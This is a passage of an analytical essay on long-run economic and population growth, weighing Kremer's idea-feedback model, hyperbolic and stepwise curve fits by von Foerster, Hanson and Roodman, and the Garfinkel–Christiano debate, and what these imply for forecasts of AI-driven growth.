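The line fits ancient times much worse. In the interval starting in 5000 BC, population grew more than ten times as fast as the slope implies. This hardly affects the overall fit, because both rates are tiny compared with modern ones. Between that interval and the one starting in 1500, population rose 85-fold but its growth rate rose only about sevenfold, more nearly in line with the square root of population than with population itself. The general equation allows for this, because growth is proportional to the square root of population when α is one half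 and φ is 0. But the early figures are largely guesses, and Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, finds that the evidence for hyperbolic growth depends heavily on the modern data.

Kremer replies that the acceleration began long before the Industrial Revolution. By Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then until AD 1, and by 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. Random errors in the population estimates should also hide the pattern rather than create it, because an estimate that is too low for one date makes the growth that follows look too fast.

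The regression treats research productivity as constant for a million years, although the human population at the start was *Homo erectus*. Brain size grew from about 900 to 1,350 cubic centimetres over this period, according to *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* (Collins, 2013). Collins therefore lets inventiveness evolve in a version of Kremer's model, where larger populations produce more of the mutations that might increase it. Population size is still the main cause of acceleration in this model, because more inventive people produce more ideas but not more mutations.

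A more basic limitation is that the regression contains no data on technology. It shows that population growth sped up as population rose, which is what the feedback would produce. But a series of unrelated improvements in climate, government or crops could have produced much the same pattern.

### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer's other test does look at technology. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice sheets raised the seas, which flooded the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. People in these places then had almost no contact with each other for thousands of years. If the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people, so their technology should have advanced faster.

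| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (chosen to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with the farming, cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, followed by mainland Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles that mainland Australians used. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which Kremer puts at about 680 square kilometres, died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off.

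Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of all five regions lining up in order of area would be 1 in 120, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island. These odds overstate how strong the evidence is. A larger region also tends to have more kinds of plants, animals and metal ores, so we might expect the same order even if the number of inventors made no difference. A few hundred people on a small island could also die out because of drought or bad luck, whatever tools they had.

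The model's densities are about right for Australia and Tasmania, but more than six times too low for the Americas. Many historians put the population of the Americas in 1500 at more than 14 million, which would make the error larger. To match the Old World, Kremer also had to assume that population responds about six times as strongly to its own size as in the regression. Kremer attributes part of these gaps to poor data and differences in land, but says they may also reflect faults in the simple model.

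Birchenall argues that the Old World is the wrong region to compare with the Americas, because Eurasia had better crops and animals. Sub-Saharan Africa is more like the Americas, since it also runs mainly from north to south and had few animals that people could domesticate. It had more people than the Americas, but Birchenall finds that its technology was no more advanced and that it had no large cities when Europeans arrived. By contrast, Teotihuacán in Mexico was among the ten largest cities in the world in AD 400.

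But cities are only one sign of technology. Comin and colleagues' technology score for 1500 is more than twice as high for Africa as for the Americas. The African score includes North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africans could have learned techniques from the rest of the Old World, so the higher score doesn't settle the matter in Kremer's favour either.

Birchenall also uses genetic diversity to estimate population before farming, because small populations lose diversity. Africans are the most genetically diverse people, which suggests that Africa once had the largest population. Yet by Birchenall's dates, farming began there last. But populations also accumulate diversity as they age, and geneticists could not yet separate the effects of age and size.

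### Can small groups keep their skills?

Tasmania also became the main example for a different theory, about how societies lose skills. In anthropologist Joseph Henrich's 2004 model, young people copy the most skilled person they know but usually do slightly worse. In a large group, someone will probably match or surpass the expert through talent or luck. This happens less often in a small group, so skills decline from one generation to the next.

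Vaesen and colleagues reject this account of Tasmania. They say the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making only one kind of object, the bone point, about 4,000 years ago. A bone point is easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. This is a serious objection to Henrich's theory but a weaker one to Kremer's, which requires only that the Tasmanians fell behind larger populations.

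Vaesen and colleagues add that Henrich's result depends on whom people copy. If children learn only from a parent, as they mostly do in many small societies, group size makes no difference to their skill.

Pacific islands offer a better test than Tasmania because there are many of them and researchers can compare how much contact the islands had with one another. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd found that around the time Europeans arrived, people on islands with small populations had simpler tools for fishing and collecting shellfish, though the sample was only ten groups. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard and colleagues found the same pattern among 40 small farming and herding societies. Population size accounted for about 39% of the variation in the total number of tool parts,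 and the risk of running out of food did not explain the result.

These are the exceptions, though. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population against at least one other explanation, and the other six found that population had no effect. In most of those six, people had more complex tools where food was less reliable. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* gives the example of two Inuit groups in Greenland that had complex equipment but only a few hundred people each.

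The positive results come from people who grew food, and the negative ones largely from hunter-gatherers. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* also mentions that population may matter more for food producers. One reason may be that hunters who keep moving camp can't carry many tools, however many they know how to make.

Vaesen and colleagues also point out that larger societies have more specialists, such as blacksmiths and carpenters, and that neither of the two positive studies allowed for this. The omission is a problem for Henrich's explanation, in which skill depends on having many people to copy. It matters less for Kremer's, since specialists are one way a larger population could produce better technology.

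*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports a laboratory experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew further over the generations only when people learned from a single predecessor, perhaps because those who saw more planes could not remember them all. But an experiment on this scale is weak evidence about how technology changes when a population grows from a million to a hundred million.

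The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that larger populations invent more. The logic of nonrival ideas is persuasive, and the evidence from the isolated regions and Pacific islands is consistent with it. But no one has measured how much faster invention becomes when population doubles, and Kremer's equation depends on that number.

### When invention outran births

If population adjusted to technology at once, faster invention would only make population grow faster, and income would never rise. Kremer therefore also considers a population that takes time to adjust. Faster progress then raises the level at which income settles, and a growing population keeps speeding up progress. People slowly become richer even though families respond to income as they always did.

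This slow rise must speed up at some point, because there is a limit to how fast people can have children. If a well-fed pre-industrial population grows by at most 1.4% a year, as DeLong estimates, and α is one half, then population growth can offset technological growth of at most 0.7% a year. This maximum is lower where land matters less. With the α of 0.29 that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for England in 1860, it is about 4% a decade, slightly below their preferred estimate of 5% for productivity growth after 1810.

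Population growth then began to fall in the demographic transition, as richer populations started to have fewer children instead of more. Kremer lists several possible reasons: wages rose, so parents gave up more pay when they spent time on children; women's wages rose relative to men's; and people became better educated. Whatever the reason, population growth no longer cancelled out the gains from better technology.

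In this account, the Industrial Revolution continued an acceleration in technology that had been under way for thousands of years. Eventually technology improved faster than the population grew. Kremer criticises theories that divide history into stagnation and growth, because they put the wheel, the plough, the compass and Euclid's geometry in the period of stagnation.

### Fewer children with more schooling

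Kremer assumes that people have fewer children once they are rich enough. In *Population, Technology, and Growth*, Galor and Weil (1997) try to explain why, starting from the speed of technological change rather than the level of income.

When methods stay the same for generations, children can learn everything they need by watching their parents, so schooling is of little use. Once methods start changing quickly, what parents know goes out of date, and being able to judge and adapt to new techniques becomes more valuable. Parents then have a reason to raise fewer children and educate each of them better. Those children grow up to improve technology faster, which makes schooling more valuable still.

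In the model, this process starts with population, which grows slowly for a very long time. As it grows, technology improves slightly faster, until progress is fast enough for parents to begin paying for education. Better technology also lets families afford more children, and at first this effect is stronger than the shift towards schooling, so population growth and income rise together. Later the shift towards schooling becomes stronger, and population growth falls.

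European history broadly fits these stages. Galor and Weil report that total output in western Europe grew by 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 0.6% a year between 1700 and 1820. By their figures, population growth absorbed two thirds of the increase in output in both periods, 40% between 1820 and 1870, and only 20% between 1929 and 1990.

In England, schooling also rose and birth rates fell, as the theory predicts. People born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805 averaged 2.3 years of schooling, compared with 5.2 years for those born between 1852 and 1856 and 9.1 for those born between 1897 and 1906. Births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 a year in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century.

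But the timing makes schooling a better explanation for the end of the process than for its beginning. English productivity had been growing since about 1600, but the generation born around 1800 still had little formal education. Many steam engines and cotton mills were running before schooling became common. Births fell later still, after income had been rising for decades.

Galor and Weil argue that invention really did speed up in the Industrial Revolution, but that thousands of years of slow population growth had led up to it. This faster invention brought about the demographic transition, which turned most of the later growth in output into higher income.

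### Production that needs little land

In *Malthus to Solow*, Hansen and Prescott (1998) explain the rise in income without assuming that invention sped up. In their model, people can produce goods on family farms, which use land, labour and capital, or in factories, which use only labour and capital. Both methods improve at a constant rate from the beginning, and people choose whichever is profitable.

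At first nobody builds factories, because they are too unproductive to pay what people can earn on farms. As farming improves, the population grows and income stays flat. The knowledge needed for factories also improves, though nobody uses it yet. Since wages are flat, factories must eventually become productive enough to pay them. Workers and capital then move out of farming, and crowding matters less and less because factories don't need land.

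In the production equation, α falls towards zero. Population growth then stops lowering income, so people can become richer even if they keep having large families. Invention doesn't have to speed up or outpace births. The Industrial Revolution happened when a method that had been improving all along became worth using.

The declining value of land relative to output supports part of this. Hansen and Prescott report that American farmland was worth 88% of a year's national output in 1870 and 9% in 1990. England's growing use of coal also supports it.

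The constant rate of progress is harder to accept, because English productivity growth seems to have sped up around 1600. A constant rate also implies that factory technology improved steadily before anyone had built a factory, which is odd because inventors learned a good deal about machines by running them.

The three explanations are mostly compatible. A larger population could have sped up invention, the inventions could have made land less important, and parents could have responded by sending their children to school. This combination fits England better than any one explanation alone, since productivity growth rose, the role of land fell and births declined only towards the end.

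### Was it bound to happen?

Population is a poor guide to where the Industrial Revolution began. By Kremer's figures, China had 330 million people in 1800 and Europe had 180 million. England had fewer than 9 million. English inventors could draw on ideas from elsewhere, but so could inventors in many other places. Kremer accepts that political and economic institutions may matter more than population when we compare countries or look at short periods.

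Jones fitted a model to world population since 25,000 BC to try to estimate how much institutions mattered. In the model, people produce about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the twentieth century as at the start. The larger population accounts for a factor of 108, and building on earlier discoveries accounts for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from what Jones calls property rights, the share of output that goes to inventors as a reward.

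However, Jones had no data on what inventors earned in ancient societies. For each period in which population grew fast enough, Jones chose the inventors' share that made the model's population match the historical estimate, and assumed a share of 5% for the twentieth century. The factor of 245 therefore includes errors in the population figures, along with everything that made people more inventive but is missing from the rest of the model, such as schools, printing and scientific methods.

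In Jones's model, something like an industrial revolution eventually happens, but its date depends on the share of income that goes to inventors. If that share had stayed at its nineteenth-century level, the model's large rise in living standards would have come more than 300 years later. The model puts income per head in 1900 at only $603, less than the $731 that one of Jones's sources gives for 1850, so it probably overstates growth in the twentieth century and understates it in the nineteenth.

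## Exponential, hyperbolic or stepwise: reading the long-run growth curve

Keynes and Landsburg judged the past by income per head, whereas Crawford recommends total output. Income per head stays nearly flat for thousands of years, then turns sharply upwards around 1800. Total output looks much the same on an ordinary scale, because output before 1800 was tiny compared with today's. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies output by ten, total output rises throughout, and the curve gets steeper.

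In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman starts his series for world output at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people at $400 each) and ends it at $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 prices. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years.

If output followed a single accelerating curve, the Industrial Revolution was a continuation of earlier growth, as Kremer believes. If output instead jumped from one steady rate of growth to another, something new began around 1800, and we can learn little about it from the earlier millennia.

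### From output back to technology

Neither series measures technology directly. In the production equation, with land constant, total output grows at

μ + (1 − α)n

where μ is the growth rate of technology and n is the growth rate of population. In a Malthusian economy with steady income, n equals μ / α. Putting that into the expression gives

μ + (1 − α) × μ / α = μ / α

Total output and population then grow at the same rate, and multiplying that rate by α gives the growth rate of technology, μ. After the demographic transition, population growth, n, depends on how many children people want instead of on μ. The expression no longer simplifies, so output alone is not enough to calculate μ.

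Suppose that technology in the valley improves by 0.5% a year and α is one half.

| | Population growth | Total output growth | Income per head growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian families | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Families with two children each | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Technology improves equally fast in both cases, but total output grows only half as fast once the population stops growing. Anyone who measured technology by output would wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

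The series can also understate an acceleration in technology. Suppose output growth rises from 0.1% a year in a Malthusian economy to 3% in a modern one, where population grows by 1% a year and α has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. Output growth has risen 30-fold, but technology growth has risen 42-fold, from 0.05% to 2.1%. (Part of the 2.1% would really come from investment in machines and buildings, which this equation leaves out.) So the relation between output growth and technology growth changes partway through a series that runs from 10,000 BC to the present.

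Before about 1500, the curve also mostly reflects population. Roodman assumes an income per head of $400 in 10,000 BC, uses Maddison's figures for AD 1, 1000 and 1500, and fills the gaps by assuming that income per head rose and fell with population. As Roodman points out, this assumption makes income per head fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, although the Black Death is thought to have raised it.

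### Three families of curve

One equation covers most of the curves that people have fitted to these series:

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

Here y stands for total output or population, and s sets the overall speed. Dividing by y gives the growth rate, s × y^B, so B determines how the growth rate changes as y increases. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and hyperbolic if B is above 0. In the simplest version of Kremer's model, B is 1. In a stepwise history, B is 0 for long periods, but s occasionally jumps.

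The table shows what follows a doubling that took 1,000 years.

| Curve | Next three doublings (years) | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, B = 0 | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | Never |
| Hyperbolic, B = 0.55 | 683, 466, 319 | About 3,150 years from the start |
| Hyperbolic, B = 1 | 500, 250, 125 | 2,000 years from the start |
| Stepwise, with a hundredfold jump after one more doubling | 1,000, 10, 10 | Never |

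Rough data make it hard to tell a few large steps from a smooth hyperbola, because in both cases growth is faster at the end than at the beginning. In a 2020 online debate about these curves, the economic historian Anton Howes added that smooth growth may itself consist of many finite improvements. When tractors replace ploughs, the first farms gain a great deal, later ones gain less, and eventually every farm has a tractor. Growth looks smooth if such improvements come close together and looks like stagnation if they come far apart.

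### The doomsday equation

The best-known hyperbola has already failed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted the formula

population = 179 billion / (years left until late 2026)^0.99

The formula gives about 1.9 billion people in late 1926, 3.7 billion in late 1976 and an infinite number in late 2026. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of about 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population. The typical error was about 7%.

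Von Foerster and colleagues, who worked in an electrical engineering department, based their argument on communication rather than on land or wages. They contrasted fruit flies in a milk bottle, whose population levels off because they compete for food, with people, who can communicate and therefore form coalitions against nature. These coalitions may become more effective as they grow, which resembles the scale feedback that Kremer later derived from the economics of ideas.

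The fitted date was 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Von Foerster and colleagues gave it as Friday 13 November. The biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026) that this was von Foerster's birthday and that the exact day was a joke. Roodman thinks they most likely chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the rest of the formula around it.

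When that Friday came, a little over 8 billion people were alive. The formula gives more than 200 billion for the start of 2026. It also implied that population would be doubling every six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). Actual population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020, according to Roodman. It is probably a little below 1% now.

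A break in a population trend shows up much sooner in the growth rate than in the total. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's projections remained fairly accurate until about 1993, and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was ahead of schedule in 1994. But by 1980 the formula implied growth of 2.1% a year, while Kremer's data show 1.8%. Population had been running ahead of the curve, so it took more than a decade of slower growth for the curve to overtake it.

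Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected doomsday and thought that some kind of regulation would stop it. The 1960 paper supports the first claim more clearly than the second. It describes population control as extraordinarily difficult and proposes a "peoplo-stat" that would cut the average family to just over two children, with laws and heavy taxes as possible means. Birth rates have since roughly halved, which Cohen attributes to people choosing to have fewer children, a possibility the equation left out.

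### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), by the economist Robin Hanson, proposes that long-run growth was stepwise. Hanson took DeLong's estimates of world output, replaced the oldest population figures, and fitted a combination of three exponential curves to the last two million years.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Largest part of the economy from |
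|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

In this account, a new mode, or way of producing things, starts as a small sector inside the old economy and grows at its own faster rate until it takes over. Hanson's example is science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World output in 1750 was taking around a century to double. Hanson considers this only weak evidence that science is the new mode.

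The model also allows transitions to be sudden or gradual. Farming and hunting competed for the same land and workers, and the fitted change from hunting to farming is sharp. The fitted change to industry is much slower because farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools.

Hanson reports an average error of 1.7% for the model with three growth modes and 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But the comparison favors the three-mode model, which has many more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola and would fit better even if growth had really accelerated smoothly.

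Later growth was slower than Hanson's curve predicted. In his model, industry and farming contribute equally in 2020, when total output should be growing at the average of their two rates, about 5.5% a year. World output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. The hyperbola also predicted growth that was too fast, by a much larger margin.

Hanson also estimated how fast a fourth mode would grow. Each mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before, if the growth of animal brains counts as the mode before hunting. Another jump of that size would bring a doubling time of one to three weeks, but that estimate rests on only three jumps, one of which isn't economic. Hanson's other model, a simple sum of four exponentials, gives doubling times from about 18 days to four years. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, its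 successor would have arrived in 1976 or 1996.

### Roodman's model with chance

Wars, plagues and lucky inventions push output off any smooth curve, and their effects persist, because a society that loses a century of growth continues from a lower level. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), which went onto a preprint server in May 2026, Roodman therefore adds chance to the hyperbolic equation. Informally,

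growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

The term δ allows for decay, such as forgotten skills. A new shock arrives at every instant and alters all later growth.

Roodman fitted this model to total output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so a doubling of output raises its growth rate by about 46%. In simulations starting from 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the runs, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Under the model, the chance that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman doesn't believe that output can become infinite, and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard theory suggests.

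The simulations show how much chance could matter. Among twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC, there is one in which output explodes by 3000 BC and others in which it still has not exploded by AD 5000. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such histories.

The fitted date moves around with the data:

| Data | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
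| Output from 10,000 BC to 2019 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with early output much lower | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with early output much higher | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Output from 1,000,000 BC, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Output from 1,000,000 BC, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Population from 10,000 BC | About 0.5 | 2175 |

These dates look reassuringly close together, except for population, but the two checks on early output move all the ancient figures in the same direction. They don't show what happens if the figure for AD 1 is too low and the one for AD 1000 too high, the kind of error that could create or hide an acceleration.

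Income per head fits the model badly. It stayed flat for so long and then rose so suddenly that Roodman estimates B at 1.7, and in the typical simulation income becomes infinite before 6600 BC. The case for a long, smooth acceleration therefore depends on total output and population.

Roodman's own tests also show that the smooth curve underpredicts nineteenth-century growth. When fitted only to data up to 1700, the model gives about a 5% chance of output reaching its 1820 level. Output in 1870 and 1913 was again above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, even though by then the data used to fit it included earlier industrial growth. If the model were right, such surprises should be scattered at random rather than clustered in one century. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern.

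### Garfinkel's objections

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) examines the evidence for a long acceleration in growth. He concludes that growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend.

Garfinkel's main complaint is about the data. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book by McEvedy and Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates of world population seldom differ by more than 30%, but Roodman explains that they agree partly because scholars copy and adjust one another's figures. In HYDE, a database that climate modellers use, the estimated uncertainty is 25% either way for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

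Older figures are even less reliable. For the period before 10,000 BC, Kremer and Roodman use three estimates from a 1960 article. Hanson replaced them with newer ones, including an estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BC. Roodman checked the source of that estimate and found that the area and density assumed there multiply to 9.65 million. When asked, the scientist who had published it readily assumed that he had made a mistake. Hanson's doubling time for hunters depends on such figures, so giving it to three digits is too precise.

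Garfinkel then asked whether the figures show acceleration even if we accept them. Using population from 10,000 BC to 1700, he estimated B at between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes 0, or ordinary exponential growth. As he added later dates one by one, B did not become clearly positive until about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was positive for most of the period, but only because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began.

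Including the Industrial Revolution makes the result look stronger but doesn't answer the question. Suppose population did not grow at all before 1700 and grew by 2% a year afterward. Population would be larger after 1700, so a regression would find a positive B even though growth had jumped only once. Kremer's close fit over a million years could arise in much the same way.

Garfinkel also looked at population estimates based on radiocarbon dating. Archaeologists estimate how a region's population changed by counting the bones, charcoal and other remains radiocarbon-dated to each period. In many regions the counts rise steeply within a few thousand years, often when intensive farming is thought to have begun, and then level off or fall. Growth in the periods containing these bursts was about as fast as the usual estimates for the world between AD 1 and 1500. This looks more like separate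 accelerations in different places than a single worldwide one, and there is little sign that growth sped up between the farming and industrial revolutions.

Garfinkel leans towards a "phase transition", in which some barrier to growth disappeared or a new feedback began around the Industrial Revolution. One such barrier could be the dependence on plants for energy before coal. He also points to South Korea, whose economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history. Population clearly doesn't explain that difference. If bad institutions can hold back one country for decades, similar barriers could have held back every country before 1800. But he doesn't think the data establish this view, and he says we are significantly ignorant about early growth.

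### Replies from Christiano and Roodman

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel that the poor data weaken the case for smooth acceleration without helping the case for steps. He accepted that the evidence for faster growth after AD 1 is fragile. Kremer's figures show how fragile it is:

| Population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
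| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million (half as many again) | 0.042% | 0.034% |

The higher figure is well within HYDE's margin of error, and it turns an acceleration into a slight slowdown. Christiano argued that this removes one piece of evidence and leaves people closer to what they believed before. He thought smooth but erratic acceleration was the more natural starting point, because a model with three modes has more parameters to adjust and fits the period since 1500 very badly. Garfinkel answered that the data since 1500 can't be used to decide between the two views, because a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like one exponential giving way to another.

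Garfinkel and Christiano also disagreed about how to weight periods of history. Garfinkel's basic regression gives every interval equal weight, and his alternative gives more weight to longer ones. Christiano would measure history in doublings of output, because he expects the growth rate to change after output has grown by a certain amount, not after a certain number of years. On that view, several thousand years in which output hardly doubled provide little evidence, and a century of stagnation today would be much stronger evidence against acceleration.

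Christiano doubted the radiocarbon evidence because people who start farming also leave different remains, and more charcoal does not necessarily mean more people. He added that a smooth process with large random shocks would produce bursts like these in individual regions. Garfinkel himself thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon counts are useless for this question.

Another dispute was about the number of causes. Garfinkel listed seven ways in which industrial societies differ from farming ones, including energy, transport, schooling, law and organised research. Christiano replied that a long list makes a sudden jump harder to explain, because they would all have had to change together. If they changed at different times, growth would have sped up gradually. Garfinkel answered that they did change within the same few centuries, whether or not anyone can fully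 explain why. That is a fair historical point, but accepting it means losing the simple explanation that made the phase transition attractive.

Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, the value Kremer found. Roodman commented that any B above 0 makes growth accelerate and sends the fitted curve to infinity at a finite date, so ruling out a B of 1 does not rule out most hyperbolic curves. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above 0 was the more important question. His range for B before 1700 reaches 0.5, close to Roodman's 0.55, so it is hard to distinguish steady growth from the acceleration in Roodman's model using those data.

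Roodman also objected that people compare curves by eye without specifying how errors should behave. Any curve fits if the errors can take any form. Under a good model they should look random, and his own model failed this test for the nineteenth century. He conceded that output in 1820 was surprisingly high for the model and that growth may well have come in episodes. But he didn't think episodes would make the future more predictable, because Hanson's steps get closer together and could lead to something very like a hyperbola.

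Garfinkel is more convincing on the evidence before 1700, and Christiano and Roodman are right that this evidence doesn't favour steps either. Yglesias's argument holds whether technology advanced at a slow, constant rate or accelerated.

### Leaving the curve after 1960

The data depart most clearly from the hyperbola in the best-measured part of the series. From 1960 onwards, each observation falls lower in the range of Roodman's predictions than the one before. Output kept growing quickly, but its growth rate stopped rising as the economy grew.

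Falling population growth explains part of the slowdown. If α is now about 0.1, a fall in population growth from 2.1% to 1% a year lowers the growth of total output by about one percentage point, even if technology improves as fast as before. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) gives this change a larger role, arguing that the loop between people and technology broke when people stopped having larger families as they grew richer.

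A broken feedback loop can't be the whole explanation, though the timing fits. Population growth slowed, but population still rose from 3 billion in 1960 to more than 8 billion now. In the simplest version of Kremer's model, technology should therefore be improving more than two and a half times as fast as it was then. The richest countries have seen no such acceleration. Roodman reports that American income per head has grown steadily since 1820, at about 1.7% a year.

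New ideas may have become harder to find. Roodman cites work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose American data from 1930 to 2015 imply a φ of about −2.1. On that estimate, each advance makes the next one considerably harder, and a growing number of researchers may only keep progress steady. But φ can't have been this low throughout history if Kremer's feedback drove growth. With φ at −2.1 and α at one half, α(1 − φ) is 1.55, and growth accelerates only when it is below 1, so population growth in the farming era would have slowed as population rose. Garfinkel similarly argues that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if its parameters come from recent data.

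Roodman replies that total progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find and each researcher achieves less, provided a richer world puts enough additional people, skills and equipment into research. In his model with several inputs, this happens under a wide range of assumptions, but only as long as extra output keeps adding to every input.

On the phase-transition view, growth rose during a one-off change from farming to industry and then settled at a new rate, so there is no broken trend to explain. One commenter on Garfinkel's post suggested a gloomier version, in which the number of most important inventions is limited, people made most of them in the past 200 years, and growth will eventually fall towards zero. Natural limits could even make output fall. When Roodman added resources that production uses up to his model, simulated output took off and then collapsed. Such a collapse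 can't account for the slowdown in growth since 1960, because world output has kept rising.

The slowdown may also be temporary. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that a pause of a century would be short on a scale of twelve thousand years. Meanwhile, the predicted date of infinite output has moved later as newer data were added. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median year was 2031, or 2022 with DeLong's figures. With data up to 2019, it was 2047.

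## What this history implies for forecasts about AI

Barak's essay on the blog Windows on Theory is about the next few decades, and little of it depends on what happened before 1800. It starts from a graph by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The graph tracks the longest software tasks that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. That length had been doubling about every seven months, which Barak rounds to six. He then asks how such growth in capability would affect total output.

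Barak draws on recent history. American income per head has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, and electrification, the combustion engine, computers and the Internet didn't change that rate. But he says growth will be unprecedented if the share of tasks that AI can't do shrinks exponentially. He compares AI with the rich countries that Japan caught up with after the Second World War, when Japanese output grew by at least about 7% a year, enough to double every decade.

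This arithmetic doesn't change if "nothing happened" is wrong. Barak's expectation that a technology as transformative as the Industrial Revolution would show up in GDP also holds, because GDP is total output. Farming eventually raised total output but not income per head, so a reader who used the opening quotation to choose which figure to watch would choose the wrong one.

### Growth jumped once, so it can jump again

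Taken literally, Landsburg's line supports a simple forecast. If growth once appeared from nothing, it could leap again, and AI is the obvious candidate.

But income growth jumped by more than technological progress did. In Landsburg's account, western income per head went from no growth to about three quarters of a percent a year. The growth rate of DeLong's rough index of technology only doubled, from 0.17% a year before 1770 to 0.33% in the following century. Much of the jump in income growth came because population growth stopped cancelling the gains from technology, which can't happen again. Income per head grows at about μ − αn, where αn is the drag from crowding. With α around 0.1 and population growing by about 1% a year, the drag today is a tenth of a percentage point, so removing it would hardly be noticeable. Another jump would have to come from faster technological progress, or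 from machines that take over people's work.

The history still shows that growth rates can change a great deal. Holden Karnofsky uses this point in *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, to answer people who think that AI-driven growth would break a pattern of constant growth and therefore needs exceptionally strong evidence. Roodman adds that economists have no simple theory of why growth should be constant. Their standard models produce steady growth only when economists assume it. Population growth, the most natural candidate for a steady driver, fell in the United States from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per head kept growing at much the same rate.

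Karnofsky thinks past data fit a long acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously. He also thinks a history of separate growth modes would only somewhat weaken the case for explosive growth. Hanson's growth modes also lead to a dramatic speed-up. Even if the next mode doubled output only every two years and lasted for twenty doublings, it would be over in forty years.

That makes the forecast seem better supported than it is. Both extrapolations assume that whatever raised the growth rate in the past will do so again. Garfinkel's explanation, a one-off phase transition, fits the same data and implies no further jump. The two or three past jumps show that a jump is possible, but they are far too few to estimate how likely one is this century.

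### Capability rose steadily, so it will not jump

A reader could take Yglesias's phrase about steadily growing capability to support the opposite forecast, although he did not make it. On that reading, AI is the latest of many improvements over a very long period, and there is no more reason to expect a leap from it than from the heavy plough.

The premise is weak, because English productivity showed no measurable growth for 350 years and then began to rise. Modern America's steady 2% growth is better evidence, but it covers only 150 years and one country. Roodman finds it hard to rule out that this steady growth is a temporary break from a longer acceleration.

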